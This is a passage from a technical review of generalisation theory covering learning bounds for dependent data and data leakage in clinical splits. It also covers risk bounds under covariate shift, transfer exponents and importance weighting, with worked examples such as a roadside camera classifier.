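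In Poudel's model of calm and crisis periods in financial markets, the probabilities of switching between the two states determine the mixing rate. Suppose a calm day has a 1% chance of being followed by a crisis day, and a crisis day has a 4% chance of being followed by a calm one. By Poudel's formula, the blocks must be 185 days long, so 2,000 trading days, or about eight years, contain only ten blocks. At 95% confidence, the term for sampling error alone is about 1.3, which makes the bound useless for an error rate, since an error rate can't exceed 1.

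Poudel's bound then adds a penalty for a change in the mix of calm and crisis days. More data from the same mix reduces the sampling term but not this penalty. Rare switches between calm and crisis are a problem for both terms, since they leave few independent blocks and make the future mix hard to estimate. The bound is probably too optimistic because it calculates the Rademacher complexity on all the training points, whereas the blocking argument justifies using only the number of blocks.

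### When dependence costs less

Dividing the sample size by the block length k is often too pessimistic. Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* that it describes the worst case, in which every data point appears k times in a row. The pessimism comes from inequalities such as Hoeffding's, which use only the range of possible losses. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance. The sum of the losses over a block of k independent points has k times the variance of a single loss, while the sum over k exact copies has k² times that variance, so a bound based on variance can reflect how strong the dependence is.

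Ziemann and colleagues extend this idea from a single average to whole classes of models trained with squared loss. For a class with d parameters, the average squared distance between the fitted model's predictions and those of the best model in the class is, with high probability, at most about

c · V · (d + ln(1/δ)) / n

Here c is a constant and n is the total number of points. The block length affects only the minimum sample size the result requires. The noise is the part of the labels that the best model doesn't predict, and V measures how much it varies when combined with the models' predictions and summed over the sample.

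Correlations can still affect the leading term through V, but correlated inputs are much less of a problem than correlated noise. If the noise cannot be predicted from the past, as in the linear regression that Ziemann and colleagues analyse, V is the ordinary noise variance and the leading term is the same as for independent data, however strongly the inputs are correlated. But if the task is to estimate the mean of the autoregressive series, the noise is correlated and V is 19 times as large, so the 1,000 points are still worth about 53 independent ones.

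The result requires several assumptions:

- The series is stationary and mixes fast enough.
- Training finds the model with the lowest squared error on the training data.
- The class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its models, or else it contains the true relation between input and label.
- Two models that are close on average cannot differ too wildly on rare inputs.

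Finite classes, bounded smooth functions and linear regression with well-behaved inputs can meet the last condition. Neural networks of a fixed size do not form a convex class, so the theorem covers their ordinary training only if one of those networks represents the true relation exactly. The minimum sample size can also be large, and in the linear regression example it grows roughly as dk².

*Generalization for slowly mixing processes* (Maurer, 2023) subtracts the mixing time τ, the number of steps until observations are nearly independent, from the sample size instead of dividing by it. With 10,000 points and a mixing time of 100, this leaves 9,900, whereas blocking would give about 100. The bound also depends on how far each observation lies from the nearest one at least τ steps earlier. If new observations keep falling close to old ones and the loss cannot change abruptly between nearby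 points, a model that did well on the old observations should do well on the new ones.

This works only for data with few independent ways to vary, because in high dimensions new points rarely fall close to old ones. The bound also uses the largest training loss instead of the average, so it is meant for models with almost no training error, although Maurer gives a way to exclude a few outliers. A model that fits noisy labels exactly does not easily satisfy the conditions, because it must change abruptly between nearly identical inputs with different labels.

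Chatterjee and colleagues show that dependence adds a term to the i.i.d. bound for any learning algorithm, including one whose output changes a lot when a single example changes. This term depends on the mixing rate, and for sufficiently fast mixing it shrinks roughly as (log n)/√n. They assume that the loss is bounded and changes smoothly with both the model and the data.

### An experiment with matched effective sizes

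In *Architecture-Aware Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks*, Gahtan and Bronstein (2025) tested how dependence affects temporal convolutional networks, which predict the next value of a series by applying learned filters to earlier values. They generated autoregressive series with correlations between 0.2 and 0.8 and trained networks of two to eight layers to predict each value from the previous 32. They measured the gap in squared error between the last 20% of each series and the first 80%.

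They argue that comparing series of equal length is unfair. At 4,096 points, the series with correlation 0.2 has an effective size of about 2,731, and the one with correlation 0.8 only about 455, so weak dependence can look better because the series contains more information. They therefore fixed the effective size at 2,000, which took 3,000 points at correlation 0.2 and 18,000 at correlation 0.8. This reversed the conclusion. The average gap was 0.018 for the strongly dependent series, 76% smaller than the 0.074 for the weakly dependent one.

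Gahtan and Bronstein conclude that strong dependence can improve generalisation when the amount of information is held fixed. But their formula for effective size applies to estimating a mean, whereas the networks were predicting the next value, and each step adds new noise. For that task, the strongly dependent series may simply have had six times as much useful data. If the generalisation gap is inversely proportional to the number of training points, six times as many points would make it 83% smaller, close to what they found.

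The evidence is also weaker than the paper suggests. It reports a p-value below 0.001, but its means and standard deviations, with 12 runs per group, imply about 0.045. The researchers also used test loss to decide when to stop training, which tends to make the measured gaps too small. A blocking bound they derived for these networks was orders of magnitude larger than the gaps they measured.

### Leakage through random splits

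Dependence does more damage when it links training examples to test examples. Suppose a clinic has 20 images of each patient and randomly assigns 80% of all images to training. For any test image, the chance that none of the patient's other 19 images are in the training set is about 0.2¹⁹, or practically zero. A flexible model can learn to recognise each patient and recall the diagnosis, and its test score will then overstate its skill at diagnosing disease.

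The same happens with time series. In a random 80/20 split, about 96% of test time points have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. Overlapping windows make this worse. *Model validation in machine learning* gives the example of brain recordings (EEG), where windows from one person share a "subject-specific spectral signature" that a model can use to identify that person.

*Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) measured the effect in data on Parkinson's disease. For voice recordings, the researchers compared splitting the data by recording with splitting it by person. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, which is 0.5 for guessing. Splitting by recording overstated AUROC by 0.11 to 0.20, depending on the protocols compared.

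A second dataset followed patients' symptoms over time. When the data were split by recording, the model appeared to predict severity modestly well, but for new patients it did no better than predicting the average severity for everyone. The model relied most heavily on age, which helps to identify a patient but is of little use for predicting how that patient's symptoms change. Replacing the linear model with a random forest, which combines many decision trees, did not help.

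The inflation is sometimes smaller. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) reports that AUROC for detecting leukaemia in images fell from 0.920 to 0.880 for one model and from 0.916 to 0.878 for another when the researchers kept each person's images on one side of the split. Both models used image features fixed in advance. The researchers expect a larger drop for networks that learn their own features, which can memorise a person's characteristic textures, but they did not test this.

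Leakage can also lead developers to choose the wrong model, because it raises the scores of models that memorise. *Refnd* (2026) compares a linear model with a small neural network for predicting how strongly peptides (short chains of amino acids) act against microbes. In a representative random split, 1,494 test peptides closely resembled training peptides and only 231 did not. The correlation between predicted and true values was 0.065 higher for the network than for the linear model. This lead shrank to 0.022 in a comparison with less overlap. When the researchers kept related peptides together, the linear model did slightly better on average.

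Such mistakes are easy to miss because the code runs normally and the results look good. In a review cited by *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan found various kinds of leakage in at least 294 papers across 17 disciplines. A similar problem occurs when benchmark questions end up in a language model's training text.

### Splitting by group, time and place

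The remedy is to split the data so that the test cases differ from the training cases in the same way that deployment cases will. *bioLeak* (2026), a software package for biomedical researchers, lets users keep together all the records from one person, batch or study, or split by time. For medical records, the main options are:

| Split | What test cases share with training cases | What the test error estimates |
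|---|---|---|
| Random, by record | Patients, hospitals and period | Error on more records from the same patients and period |
| By patient | Hospitals and period | Error on new patients at the same hospitals |
| By time | Hospitals, and often patients | Error on later cases at the same hospitals |
| By hospital | Often the period | Error on patients at a new hospital |

Splitting by patient is right for a diagnostic model meant for new patients. If a monitor learns from its owner's earlier readings, its developers should instead train on each person's earlier readings and test on later ones. Splitting by patient would be too strict a test, because the monitor will have its owner's earlier readings when it is in use. A random split would be too lenient, because the model could train on readings taken just after the ones it is tested on.

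The groups kept together in a split must also be large enough. If members of a family resemble each other, all their records belong on the same side of the split. *Model validation in machine learning* suggests checking whether a model can predict people's identities from the features, and whether accuracy is much higher when the data are split by record than by person. Every step that learns from the data must also use only the training part. In a separate test in the Parkinson's study, the researchers selected gene measurements by their association with the diagnosis. Using the whole dataset for this selection made a model with a score of 0.71 appear almost perfect.

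Cutting a time series into past and future may not fully separate training from test data, because windows near the cut can overlap. Gahtan and Bronstein avoided this by building their windows separately within the training and test segments. Leaving a gap between the segments also weakens the dependence that remains, which is why Yu's method separates its blocks. A single cut gives only one test period, so Poudel used a rolling design, training on eight years, testing on the next two, then moving both periods forward by two years and repeating. This produced 84 test windows across ten stock indices.

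None of these splits makes the test cases independent. If the clinic holds out 10 patients with 20 images each, and the model's errors on the same patient have correlation 0.5, the 200 test images give about as much information as 19 independent ones. For a model with a 20% error rate, the standard error is then about 9 percentage points, compared with less than 3 for 200 independent images. Rotating the test set so that every patient appears in it once makes better use of the data. Poudel accounted for dependence between results by resampling whole windows when calculating uncertainty, because the results of the five models he tested in each window were not independent.

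Splits by time and place measure distribution shift as well as leakage. Under a random split by patient, the training and test patients come from the same distribution, so if the score is lower than under a split by record, this is mainly because the model can no longer rely on memorised patients. If the score falls further when developers hold out a whole hospital, part of that fall may come from different equipment, staff or patients, which is a difference between P and Q.

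## How much error can grow when the two distributions are close

A hospital that adopts a model often has no labels to test it with, but its staff may know roughly how their patients differ from the training patients. If the difference is small, the model's error should not rise much. The simplest theorems that make this precise give an upper limit on a fixed model's risk on Q under covariate shift, based on its risk on P and a measure of how far Q is from P.

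### Three bounds for a fixed model

Let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities of an input x in training and in deployment, and let ℓ(x) be the model's expected loss on that input, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under covariate shift ℓ(x) stays the same, so

risk on Q − risk on P = Σ [q(x) − p(x)] ℓ(x)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. (Continuous inputs need densities and an integral, but the arguments are the same.)

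The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. It equals the sum of q(x) − p(x) over the inputs that are more common in deployment. In the formula above, each of those inputs adds at most q(x) − p(x), because the loss is at most 1, and the other inputs add nothing or subtract. Therefore

risk on Q ≤ risk on P + total variation

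Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) extend the bound to concept shift in *A theory of learning from different domains* by adding a term for how much the labels change. They measure the distance between the two distributions as twice the total variation. The factor of 2 is unnecessary, and Tian (2024) omits it in *Lecture 2*.

Another bound uses the density ratio q(x)/p(x), which is how many times more likely an input is in deployment than in training. If the largest ratio is W, then

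risk on Q = Σ p(x) [q(x)/p(x)] ℓ(x) ≤ W × risk on P

The chi-squared divergence averages the squared distance of the density ratio from 1:

χ² = Σ p(x) [q(x)/p(x) − 1]²

Since q(x)/p(x) − 1 averages to zero over P, subtracting a constant from the loss does not change the difference between the two risks:

risk on Q − risk on P = Σ p(x) [q(x)/p(x) − 1] [ℓ(x) − risk on P]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square values, which gives

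risk on Q ≤ risk on P + √(χ² × variance of the loss on P)

*Generalization Bounds for Causal Regression* (2024) uses an equivalent inequality to estimate treatment effects when the patients who received a treatment differ from the whole population.

For the roadside camera, suppose the mix of day and night images changes between training and deployment, but the distribution of images within each group stays the same. The share of night images rises from 2% to 20%, so the total variation is 0.18 and the largest density ratio is 10. The chi-squared divergence is 0.98 × (0.80/0.98 − 1)² + 0.02 × (10 − 1)², or about 1.65. For an error rate of 1.58%, the variance of the loss is 0.0158 × 0.9842, or about 0.0156. The middle row of this table gives the resulting bounds, and the other rows give bounds for other risks on P with the same shift.

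| Risk on P | Total variation bound | Density-ratio bound | Chi-squared bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18.1% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| 1.58% | 19.6% | 15.8% | 17.6% |
| 5.8% | 23.8% | 58% | 35.9% |

The true risk on Q is 6.8%, so all three bounds are correct, but each is more than double the true risk. The best bound depends on the model, because the total variation bound adds 18 points however accurate the model is, while the other two fall towards zero as the risk on P does. The last row uses 5.8%, the highest risk on P that the compression bound allowed for this classifier. Developers who knew only this limit, and not the true risk of 1.58%, would get a density-ratio bound of 58%, because that bound multiplies any uncertainty about overfitting by 10.

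Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, derive a related bound from the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the two densities and lies between 0 and 1. For the camera, this bound is 18.7%. Computing it requires only the mean and variance of the model's loss on a sample from P, and an upper limit on the distance from P to Q. Many earlier guarantees also required the model's output to change smoothly with its input, which is hard to verify for a large network. This one does not, so Weber and colleagues could apply it to full-sized ImageNet classifiers and obtain the first nontrivial guarantees for them.

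### Why the bounds are loose

None of these bounds can be improved without more information about the shift or the model, because for each distance some Q reaches the limit. *DARC* (2026), a paper on choosing among a language model's answers, derives the worst case for the chi-squared bound. For the camera, this is a distribution in which each image the model gets wrong is about 11 times as common and every other image is 16% rarer. The chi-squared divergence is again 1.65, and the risk is exactly 17.6%.

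The real shift from day to night does not single out the model's mistakes like this. On P, 62% of the mistakes occur in daytime images, which become rarer in deployment. The density-ratio bound still multiplies the contribution of these mistakes by 10, from 0.98 points to 9.8, when their true contribution in deployment is 0.8. The bound is correct for the night mistakes, whose contribution rises from 0.6 points to 6.0. The total variation bound has a different weakness, because it allows for the model being wrong on every additional night image and right on every daytime image replaced.

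Knowing more about the model's error rates tightens the bounds considerably. If the developers know that the error rate is 1% by day and 30% at night, they can multiply the total variation by the 29-point difference. This gives exactly the shift gap of 5.22 points, so the bound equals the true 6.8%. If they know only that neither error rate exceeds 40%, the total variation bound still falls from 19.6% to 8.8%.

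The chi-squared bound improves in a similar way. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) shows that under covariate shift, we can replace the loss on each case with its average for that input. For the camera, we can even average over all night images, since they share the same density ratio. The loss then takes only the values 1% and 30%, and its variance falls from 0.0156 to 0.00165. The bound becomes 1.58% + √(1.65 × 0.00165), which is again 6.8%.

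Developers who knew all this could calculate the risk on Q directly, so the bounds are more useful when developers know the size of a shift but only roughly how the model's errors are distributed.

### Ignoring what is rare in deployment

A tiny part of the data can make the density-ratio bound useless. Suppose snow appears in 1% of the camera's deployment images but only one in 100,000 training images. The largest density ratio is now 1,000, so the bound exceeds 100%, and the chi-squared bound rises to about 44%. But snow can add at most one percentage point to the error rate.

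The ε-weight ratio avoids this by considering only events that make up at least a share ε of deployment:

r(ε) = minimum of P(E)/Q(E) over all events E with Q(E) ≥ ε

If r(ε) is 0.1, any event with probability at least ε in deployment is at least a tenth as likely in training. For ε = 5%, the worst event for the camera is all the snow images (1% of deployment) plus some of the night images (4%). Its probability in training is 0.001% + 0.4%, so the ratio is about 0.08. If the event contained only night images, the ratio would be 0.1, and if training contained no snow at all, it would still be 0.08, so the snow hardly matters.

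The measure dates from *Domain adaptation*, a 2012 conference paper that asked whether a larger sample can make up for coming from the wrong distribution. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give a short proof that it can, if r(ε) is above zero. Their theorem assumes independent training examples from P and a class of models with VC dimension d, one of which labels every input correctly. If the number of examples is at least

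C · d / (ε r(ε)) · log( 1 / (δ ε r(ε)) )

for a certain constant C, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class that fits all the training examples has an error rate of at most ε on Q.

The proof has two steps:

1. Take any model whose error rate on Q is at least ε. The inputs it gets wrong form an event with probability at least ε in deployment, so by the definition of r(ε), their probability in training is at least ε r(ε).
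2. Apply the classical theorem for i.i.d. data with ε r(ε) in place of ε. Given enough examples, no model with an error rate that high on P is likely to fit all of them.

The second step is easy to check for a finite class. A model with an error rate of at least ε r(ε) on P fits m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε r(ε))^m, which is less than exp(−ε r(ε) m). With N models in the class, the chance that any bad one survives is at most N times this. Setting the total equal to δ gives

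m = [ln N + ln(1/δ)] / (ε r(ε))

There are 2^8,000 possible files of 8,000 bits. For a class of that size, the formula requires about 111,000 examples for an error rate of 5% with 95% confidence if P and Q are the same, and about 1.4 million if r(ε) is 0.08.

The assumption that some model is always right is important. For noisy labels, Aaronson and colleagues prove that the model with the lowest training error has an error rate on Q of at most

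(opt + λ) / r(ε) + ε

where opt is the lowest error rate on P that any model in the class achieves, and λ is the lowest possible sum of one model's error rates on P and Q. The required number of examples now grows as 1/(ε r(ε))². If the same model is best on both distributions, with an error rate of 1% on each, the first term is 3% divided by 0.08, or nearly 38%. More data does not reduce this term. Some errors on P are unavoidable, and the bound must allow for the possibility that they fall on inputs that become more common.

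### How training data lose value

Flexible methods can often manage without an exact match between training and deployment inputs. A nearest-neighbour classifier predicts the most common label among the training examples closest to an input, so it needs enough training examples nearby. In Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, the measure of distance therefore compares the probabilities of small neighbourhoods. Let B(x, t) be the set of inputs within distance t of x, and let Δ be the greatest distance between any two inputs. The transfer exponent is the smallest γ for which some positive constant c satisfies

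P(B(x, t)) ≥ c · (t/Δ)^γ · Q(B(x, t))

for practically every deployment input x and every t up to Δ. If γ is 0, every neighbourhood that matters in deployment has a similar share of the training data, up to a constant factor. If γ is 2, halving the size of the neighbourhood can make its training share four times smaller relative to its deployment share.

A bounded density ratio implies a transfer exponent of 0, but the exponent can be finite even when the ratio is unbounded or undefined. If deployment inputs are spread evenly over the interval from −1 to 1 and the training density is proportional to x², the density ratio is infinite at 0, but the exponent is 2. If training inputs fill a cube and deployment inputs lie on a flat surface through it, the training distribution gives the surface zero probability, so there is no density ratio to calculate. The exponent is the cube's dimension minus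 the surface's, 3 − 2 = 1. If training inputs instead lie on the surface and deployment inputs fill the cube, the exponent is infinite, because most points of the cube have no training data nearby.

Kpotufe and Martinet then prove how many deployment examples a training set is worth. With n_P labelled examples from P and n_Q from Q, the best possible classifier does about as well as one trained on

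n_P^a + n_Q, where a = d₀ / (d₀ + γ/α)

labelled examples from Q. Here α, which is at most 1, describes how smoothly the label's probability varies with the input. In the simpler of their two settings, where Q covers its region fairly evenly, d₀ = 2 + d/α, with d the dimension of the deployment inputs. The next table takes d = 2 and α = 1 and leaves out constant factors.

| Transfer exponent | Deployment examples that 1,000,000 training examples are worth | Increase in training data needed to double that value |
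|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 2 times |
| 1 | 63,000 | 2.4 times |
| 2 | 10,000 | 2.8 times |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4 times |
| Infinite | About 1 | No increase is enough |

A few thousand labels from deployment would help more than the million training examples if the exponent were 4, but would add almost nothing if it were 0. An ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier achieves these rates if it uses the right number of neighbours, and no method can do better in the worst case.

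This is a worst case over all smooth relations between input and label. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, define the exponent for a fixed class of models with a finite VC dimension. They compare excess errors, meaning how much worse a model does than the best one in the class, and require that

constant × (excess error on P) ≥ (excess error on Q)^γ

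for every model in the class. If the labels contain no noise, n_P training examples are then worth about n_P^(1/γ) deployment examples.

Their example is a classifier that splits a line at one point, and the correct point is 0. Deployment inputs are spread evenly, but the training density just above 0 is proportional to the distance from 0, so training examples near the boundary are scarce. A split at t has an error proportional to t² on P and to t on Q, so γ = 2. A million training examples reduce the error on P to about one in a million, but they reduce the error on Q only to about one in a thousand, the same as 1,000 deployment examples would.

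The exponent can also be less than 1, which makes training data more useful than deployment data. This happens if training inputs concentrate near the boundary, where they are most informative. If γ is ½, 1,000 training examples are as useful as about a million from deployment. Cleaner labels have a similar effect, for example when the training data come from a laboratory and the deployment data from the field.

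Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that, for such a fixed class, training on only the more useful of the two datasets is as good as combining them, up to constant factors. This is not true of every problem, such as estimating smooth curves whose inputs have no upper limit, which Zamolodtchikov (2026) studies in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*. If the training density falls as x^−6 and the deployment density as x^−4, large inputs are rarer in training. By his formula, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, a million training examples alone give a squared error of about 0.001, as do 32,000 deployment examples alone, while the two datasets together give about 0.00056. Training examples are plentiful in the middle of the range and deployment examples cover the ends, so a method that adjusts the number of neighbours to the local density can benefit from both.

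The ordinary transfer exponent gives no information here because, as *Transfer Learning under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes, it is infinite whenever large inputs are sufficiently more common in deployment than in training. Zamolodtchikov replaces it with the average of p(X)^−γ over deployment inputs, which is large when many of those inputs fall where training data are sparse. The relevant quantity is the largest γ for which this average is finite, and here a larger value means easier transfer.

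The transfer exponent depends on the worst point, so averaging can also help when inputs are bounded. *Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes an integrated version that averages over deployment inputs instead. For example, if the training density on the interval from −1 to 1 is proportional to the square root of the distance from 0, the ordinary exponent is ½. The integrated exponent is the same as with no shift, because the region near 0 where training data are sparse is so small.

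### Inputs that never occur in training

Suppose a software update changes the font of the time stamp in the corner of every camera image. No deployment image could now have occurred in training, so the total variation is 1, the density ratio and chi-squared divergence are infinite, and r(ε) is 0 for every ε. If the distance between images is the difference between their pixels, the transfer exponent is also infinite. The bounds therefore allow an error rate of 100%, although the classifier may work exactly as before.

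A better proof would not remove this limit, because two models can give the same answer for every image with the old font and opposite answers for every image with the new one. They have the same training error and the same risk on P, so any bound based only on these and on the distance between P and Q is the same for both, even if only one of them works on the new font.

Smaller gaps affect some of the bounds less. If 1% of deployment images show snow and no training image does, the density ratio and the chi-squared divergence are still infinite, but the total variation rises only from 0.18 to 0.19, which gives a bound of 20.6%. This bound is finite because it allows for the model being wrong on every snow image. The ε-weight ratio is also still useful if ε is larger than 1%.

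Any further conclusion requires an assumption about how the model or the true relation extends to new inputs. Hanneke and Kpotufe give an example where restricting the class of models is enough. Training inputs lie on one sphere and deployment inputs on a larger sphere with the same centre, as if someone had changed the units of measurement. The spheres share no points, but every model in the class is a flat boundary through the centre, so each model makes the same share of errors on both. The transfer exponent for this class is 1, and the training data are as useful as deployment data. Aaronson and colleagues instead compare P and Q only on the features that the model and the true rule use.

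### What unlabelled deployment data can reveal

Total variation, density ratios and the chi-squared divergence depend only on the inputs, so in principle developers can estimate them without labels, although they cannot check the assumption of covariate shift this way. Estimation is easy for the camera because the clock shows which images were taken at night. With 1,000 deployment images, the standard error of the estimated night share is about 1.3 percentage points. The largest density ratio is harder to estimate, even for the camera, because it depends on the rarest inputs. A sample of 10,000 training images would probably contain no snow, so the developers could not tell a ratio of 1,000 from an infinite one.

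Ben-David and colleagues point out that no method can accurately estimate total variation from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, so developers who don't know in advance what has changed may be unable to estimate it. Suppose each input consists of 50 yes-or-no answers, which allows about 10^15 combinations, and the developers have a million inputs from each distribution. If P and Q both give every combination the same probability, the total variation is 0, and the two samples will almost certainly have no input in common. If P covers a random half of the combinations and Q covers the other half, the total variation is 1, but the samples will look just the same.

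High dimension also makes the true distances large. Suppose deployment shifts the mean of a normally distributed feature by 0.3 standard deviations. For one feature, the total variation is 0.12 and the chi-squared divergence is 0.09. For 100 independent features, each shifted by this amount, these values rise to 0.87 and about 8,100. The total variation bound for the camera's classifier would then be about 88%, and the chi-squared bound would be far above 100%. The largest density ratio is infinite even for one feature, because the ratio grows without limit in one direction.

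Ben-David and colleagues make the estimate feasible by considering only events in which two models from a chosen class disagree. The largest difference in how often P and Q produce such an event can replace the total variation in the bound. A closely related distance, based on the events that single models pick out, can be estimated by training a classifier from the class to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. The lower its error, the further apart the distributions are. For a class with VC dimension 100, their result guarantees an estimate of this distance to within about 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a million unlabelled inputs of each kind, but only to within 0.63 with 10,000 of each. Finding the best classifier usually takes too much computation, and a weaker one makes the distributions look closer than they are.

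The drawback is an additional term in the bound, again λ, the lowest sum of error rates that one model can achieve on P and Q. Calculating it requires labels from deployment. About two thirds of the results listed in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) contain some term that cannot be determined from the available data.

Theorists have reached different conclusions about how much unlabelled deployment data can help. Kpotufe and Martinet's limits hold even when both input distributions are known exactly, so no amount of unlabelled data improves their rates. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, assume instead that a small class contains a perfect model for deployment. The total number of examples needed still grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, but most can be unlabelled examples from deployment, which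 are often much cheaper than labelled ones.

Hanneke and Kpotufe use unlabelled inputs to decide whether to buy more labels. In their procedure, the developers compare all the models in the class that fit the training data about as well as the best one. If these models make nearly the same predictions on the unlabelled deployment inputs, the choice among them hardly matters, provided that the best model for P is also the best for Q. Otherwise the developers buy more labels from both distributions, doubling their spending each round, until one of the two datasets is sufficient. The total cost is close to that of the cheaper dataset alone, and the developers need not estimate the transfer exponent. The procedure is theoretical, since nobody can search through every large neural network that fits a training set.

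## Reweighting training data and training for the worst case

Developers can correct for covariate shift by weighting each training example by the density ratio, if they know that ratio or can estimate it from unlabelled deployment inputs. If they do not know what deployment will look like, they can instead train for the worst case in a set of possible distributions.

### Weighting by the density ratio

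Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training example by w(x) = q(x)/p(x), the density ratio of its input. With ℓ(x) again the model's expected loss on input x, the weighted loss averages to

Σ p(x) [q(x)/p(x)] ℓ(x) = Σ q(x) ℓ(x) = risk on Q

The training probabilities cancel, so for a model fixed in advance, the expected value of the weighted average loss over a sample from P is the risk on Q. This requires p(x) > 0 wherever q(x) > 0, because no weight can make up for an input that never appears in training.

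For the roadside camera, a daytime image has weight 0.80/0.98, or about 0.816, and a night image has weight 10. In the random test set of 10,000 images, the classifier got 98 daytime and 60 night images wrong, so the weighted error rate is (98 × 0.816 + 60 × 10)/10,000 = 6.8%. This estimates the risk on Q, although every image came from P.

The same argument works for label shift, with weights that depend on the class. In the earlier flu example, each summer patient with flu gets a weight of 6 and each summer patient without flu gets a weight of 0.74. Concept shift is harder because estimating its weights requires labelled data from both distributions (Kouw and Loog, 2018, *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*).

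When the ratio is unknown, developers can fit one distribution to the training inputs and another to the deployment inputs, then divide. Kouw and Loog warn that doing this with normal distributions tends to produce highly variable weights. Other methods estimate the ratio directly. Kernel mean matching, for example, finds non-negative weights, averaging about 1, that make the weighted training inputs as similar as possible to the deployment inputs.

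### The cost in variance

Unequal weights make an average less precise, because a few examples with large weights dominate it. The usual measure of the loss is the weighted effective sample size:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² ≈ n / (1 + χ²)

The approximation holds for large samples because the weights average 1 over P and their squares average 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the last section. For the camera, χ² is about 1.65, so 10,000 weighted images are equivalent to about 3,770 unweighted ones.

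This figure assumes that the quantity being averaged varies equally for all inputs. The camera's errors are concentrated in the night images, which also have the largest weights, so the error rate estimate is less precise than the figure implies. The weighted estimate of 6.8% has a standard error of about 0.78 percentage points, compared with 0.25 for 10,000 images from deployment. The 10,000 training images therefore estimate the error rate about as precisely as 1,050 images from deployment would.

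Rare inputs can make the weights misleading. If snow has a density ratio of 1,000, as in the last section, most samples of 10,000 training images contain no snow. The weights in those samples look harmless even though snow does not affect the estimate at all. In a sample with one snow image, that image carries about 9% of the total weight, and the effective sample size falls to about 116.

The weights can even have infinite variance. Kouw and Loog give the example of a normally distributed input with variance 1 in training and a larger variance in deployment. The variance of the weights becomes infinite once the deployment variance reaches 2. One example is then likely to receive nearly all the weight, so training effectively fits only that example.

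### Weights and models that are too simple

Despite this drawback, weighting is worthwhile if the model cannot be accurate everywhere. Suppose the true relation is y = x², and inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2 in training and between 1 and 2 in deployment. The weights are 0 below x = 1 and 2 above it. With plenty of noiseless data, ordinary least squares gives the line y = 2x − 2/3, and weighted least squares gives y = 3x − 13/6.

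| Fitted model | Mean squared error, x from 0 to 1 | Mean squared error, x from 1 to 2 (deployment) |
|---|---|---|
| Line, unweighted | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| Line, weighted | 1.34 | 0.0056 |
| Quadratic, weighted or unweighted | 0 | 0 |

Weighting cuts the line's error in deployment by a factor of 16 but makes its error 15 times as large on inputs that never occur in deployment. The quadratic avoids this tradeoff because the same curve is best on both halves of the range. Flexibility is important under covariate shift because a class that contains the true relation has a single model that is best for every distribution of inputs.

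For such a class, weighting makes the fit worse. If the label noise has variance σ², the unweighted quadratic's expected squared error in deployment is about 3σ²/n for large n, not counting the noise itself. The weighted fit ignores the half of the data below x = 1, so its error is about 6σ²/n.

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that for large samples the density ratio gives the best weights if the model class does not contain the truth, and equal weights are best if it does. For moderate samples, the best weights lie somewhere in between. In the example of the line, the large-sample formulas give a noise error of about 2σ²/n with equal weights and 4σ²/n with density-ratio weights. If σ² is 1, density-ratio weighting adds more error through noise than it removes through better fit until there are about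 24 measurements.

Shimodaira compared only different ways of weighting the examples. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, compare unweighted maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the training labels most probable, with every possible method. They prove that when the class contains the truth and the sample is large enough, no method has a better worst-case error on Q by more than a constant factor. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error is

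trace( I_Q I_P⁻¹ ) / n

Here I_P and I_Q are the Fisher information matrices, which measure how much an example from each distribution typically reveals about the parameters. The inverse of I_P describes how uncertain the parameters are after training, and I_Q describes how much parameter errors matter in deployment.

This formula does not include the density ratio, and its absence makes a large difference in high dimensions. In the last section's example of 100 normally distributed features, each shifted by 0.3 standard deviations, the chi-squared divergence was about 8,100, so a million weighted examples would have an effective sample size of about 120. For a linear regression on those features, the trace in Ge and colleagues' formula rises only from 100 to 109, so the unweighted fit has about 9% more error than it would without the shift.

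Ge and colleagues argue that their assumption is increasingly realistic because large modern models can represent almost any relation. But their proof also requires the data to determine the parameters uniquely, and they don't when a network can fit its training data in many ways. Flexible methods that rely on a penalty to avoid overfitting fall between the two cases. Ge and colleagues cite a result by Ma and colleagues on kernel regression, which predicts from the labels of similar training inputs. If the density ratio is bounded, unweighted fitting with a suitable penalty is enough. If the ratio is unbounded but its square has a finite average, unweighted fitting can be suboptimal, and weighting with a cap on the largest weights avoids this problem.

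When the model class does not contain the true model, unweighted training can converge to the wrong model even with unlimited data. Ge and colleagues prove that weighted training can still find the best model in the class if the density ratio is bounded. They also prove that no method does better, but only for specially constructed cases.

### Models that fit every training example

Weights affect the trained model by changing which errors count most. But if a model has zero loss on every training example, the weighted sum is zero whatever the weights are. For example, if a camera classifier has zero loss on all its training images, counting the night images ten times doesn't change its training loss.

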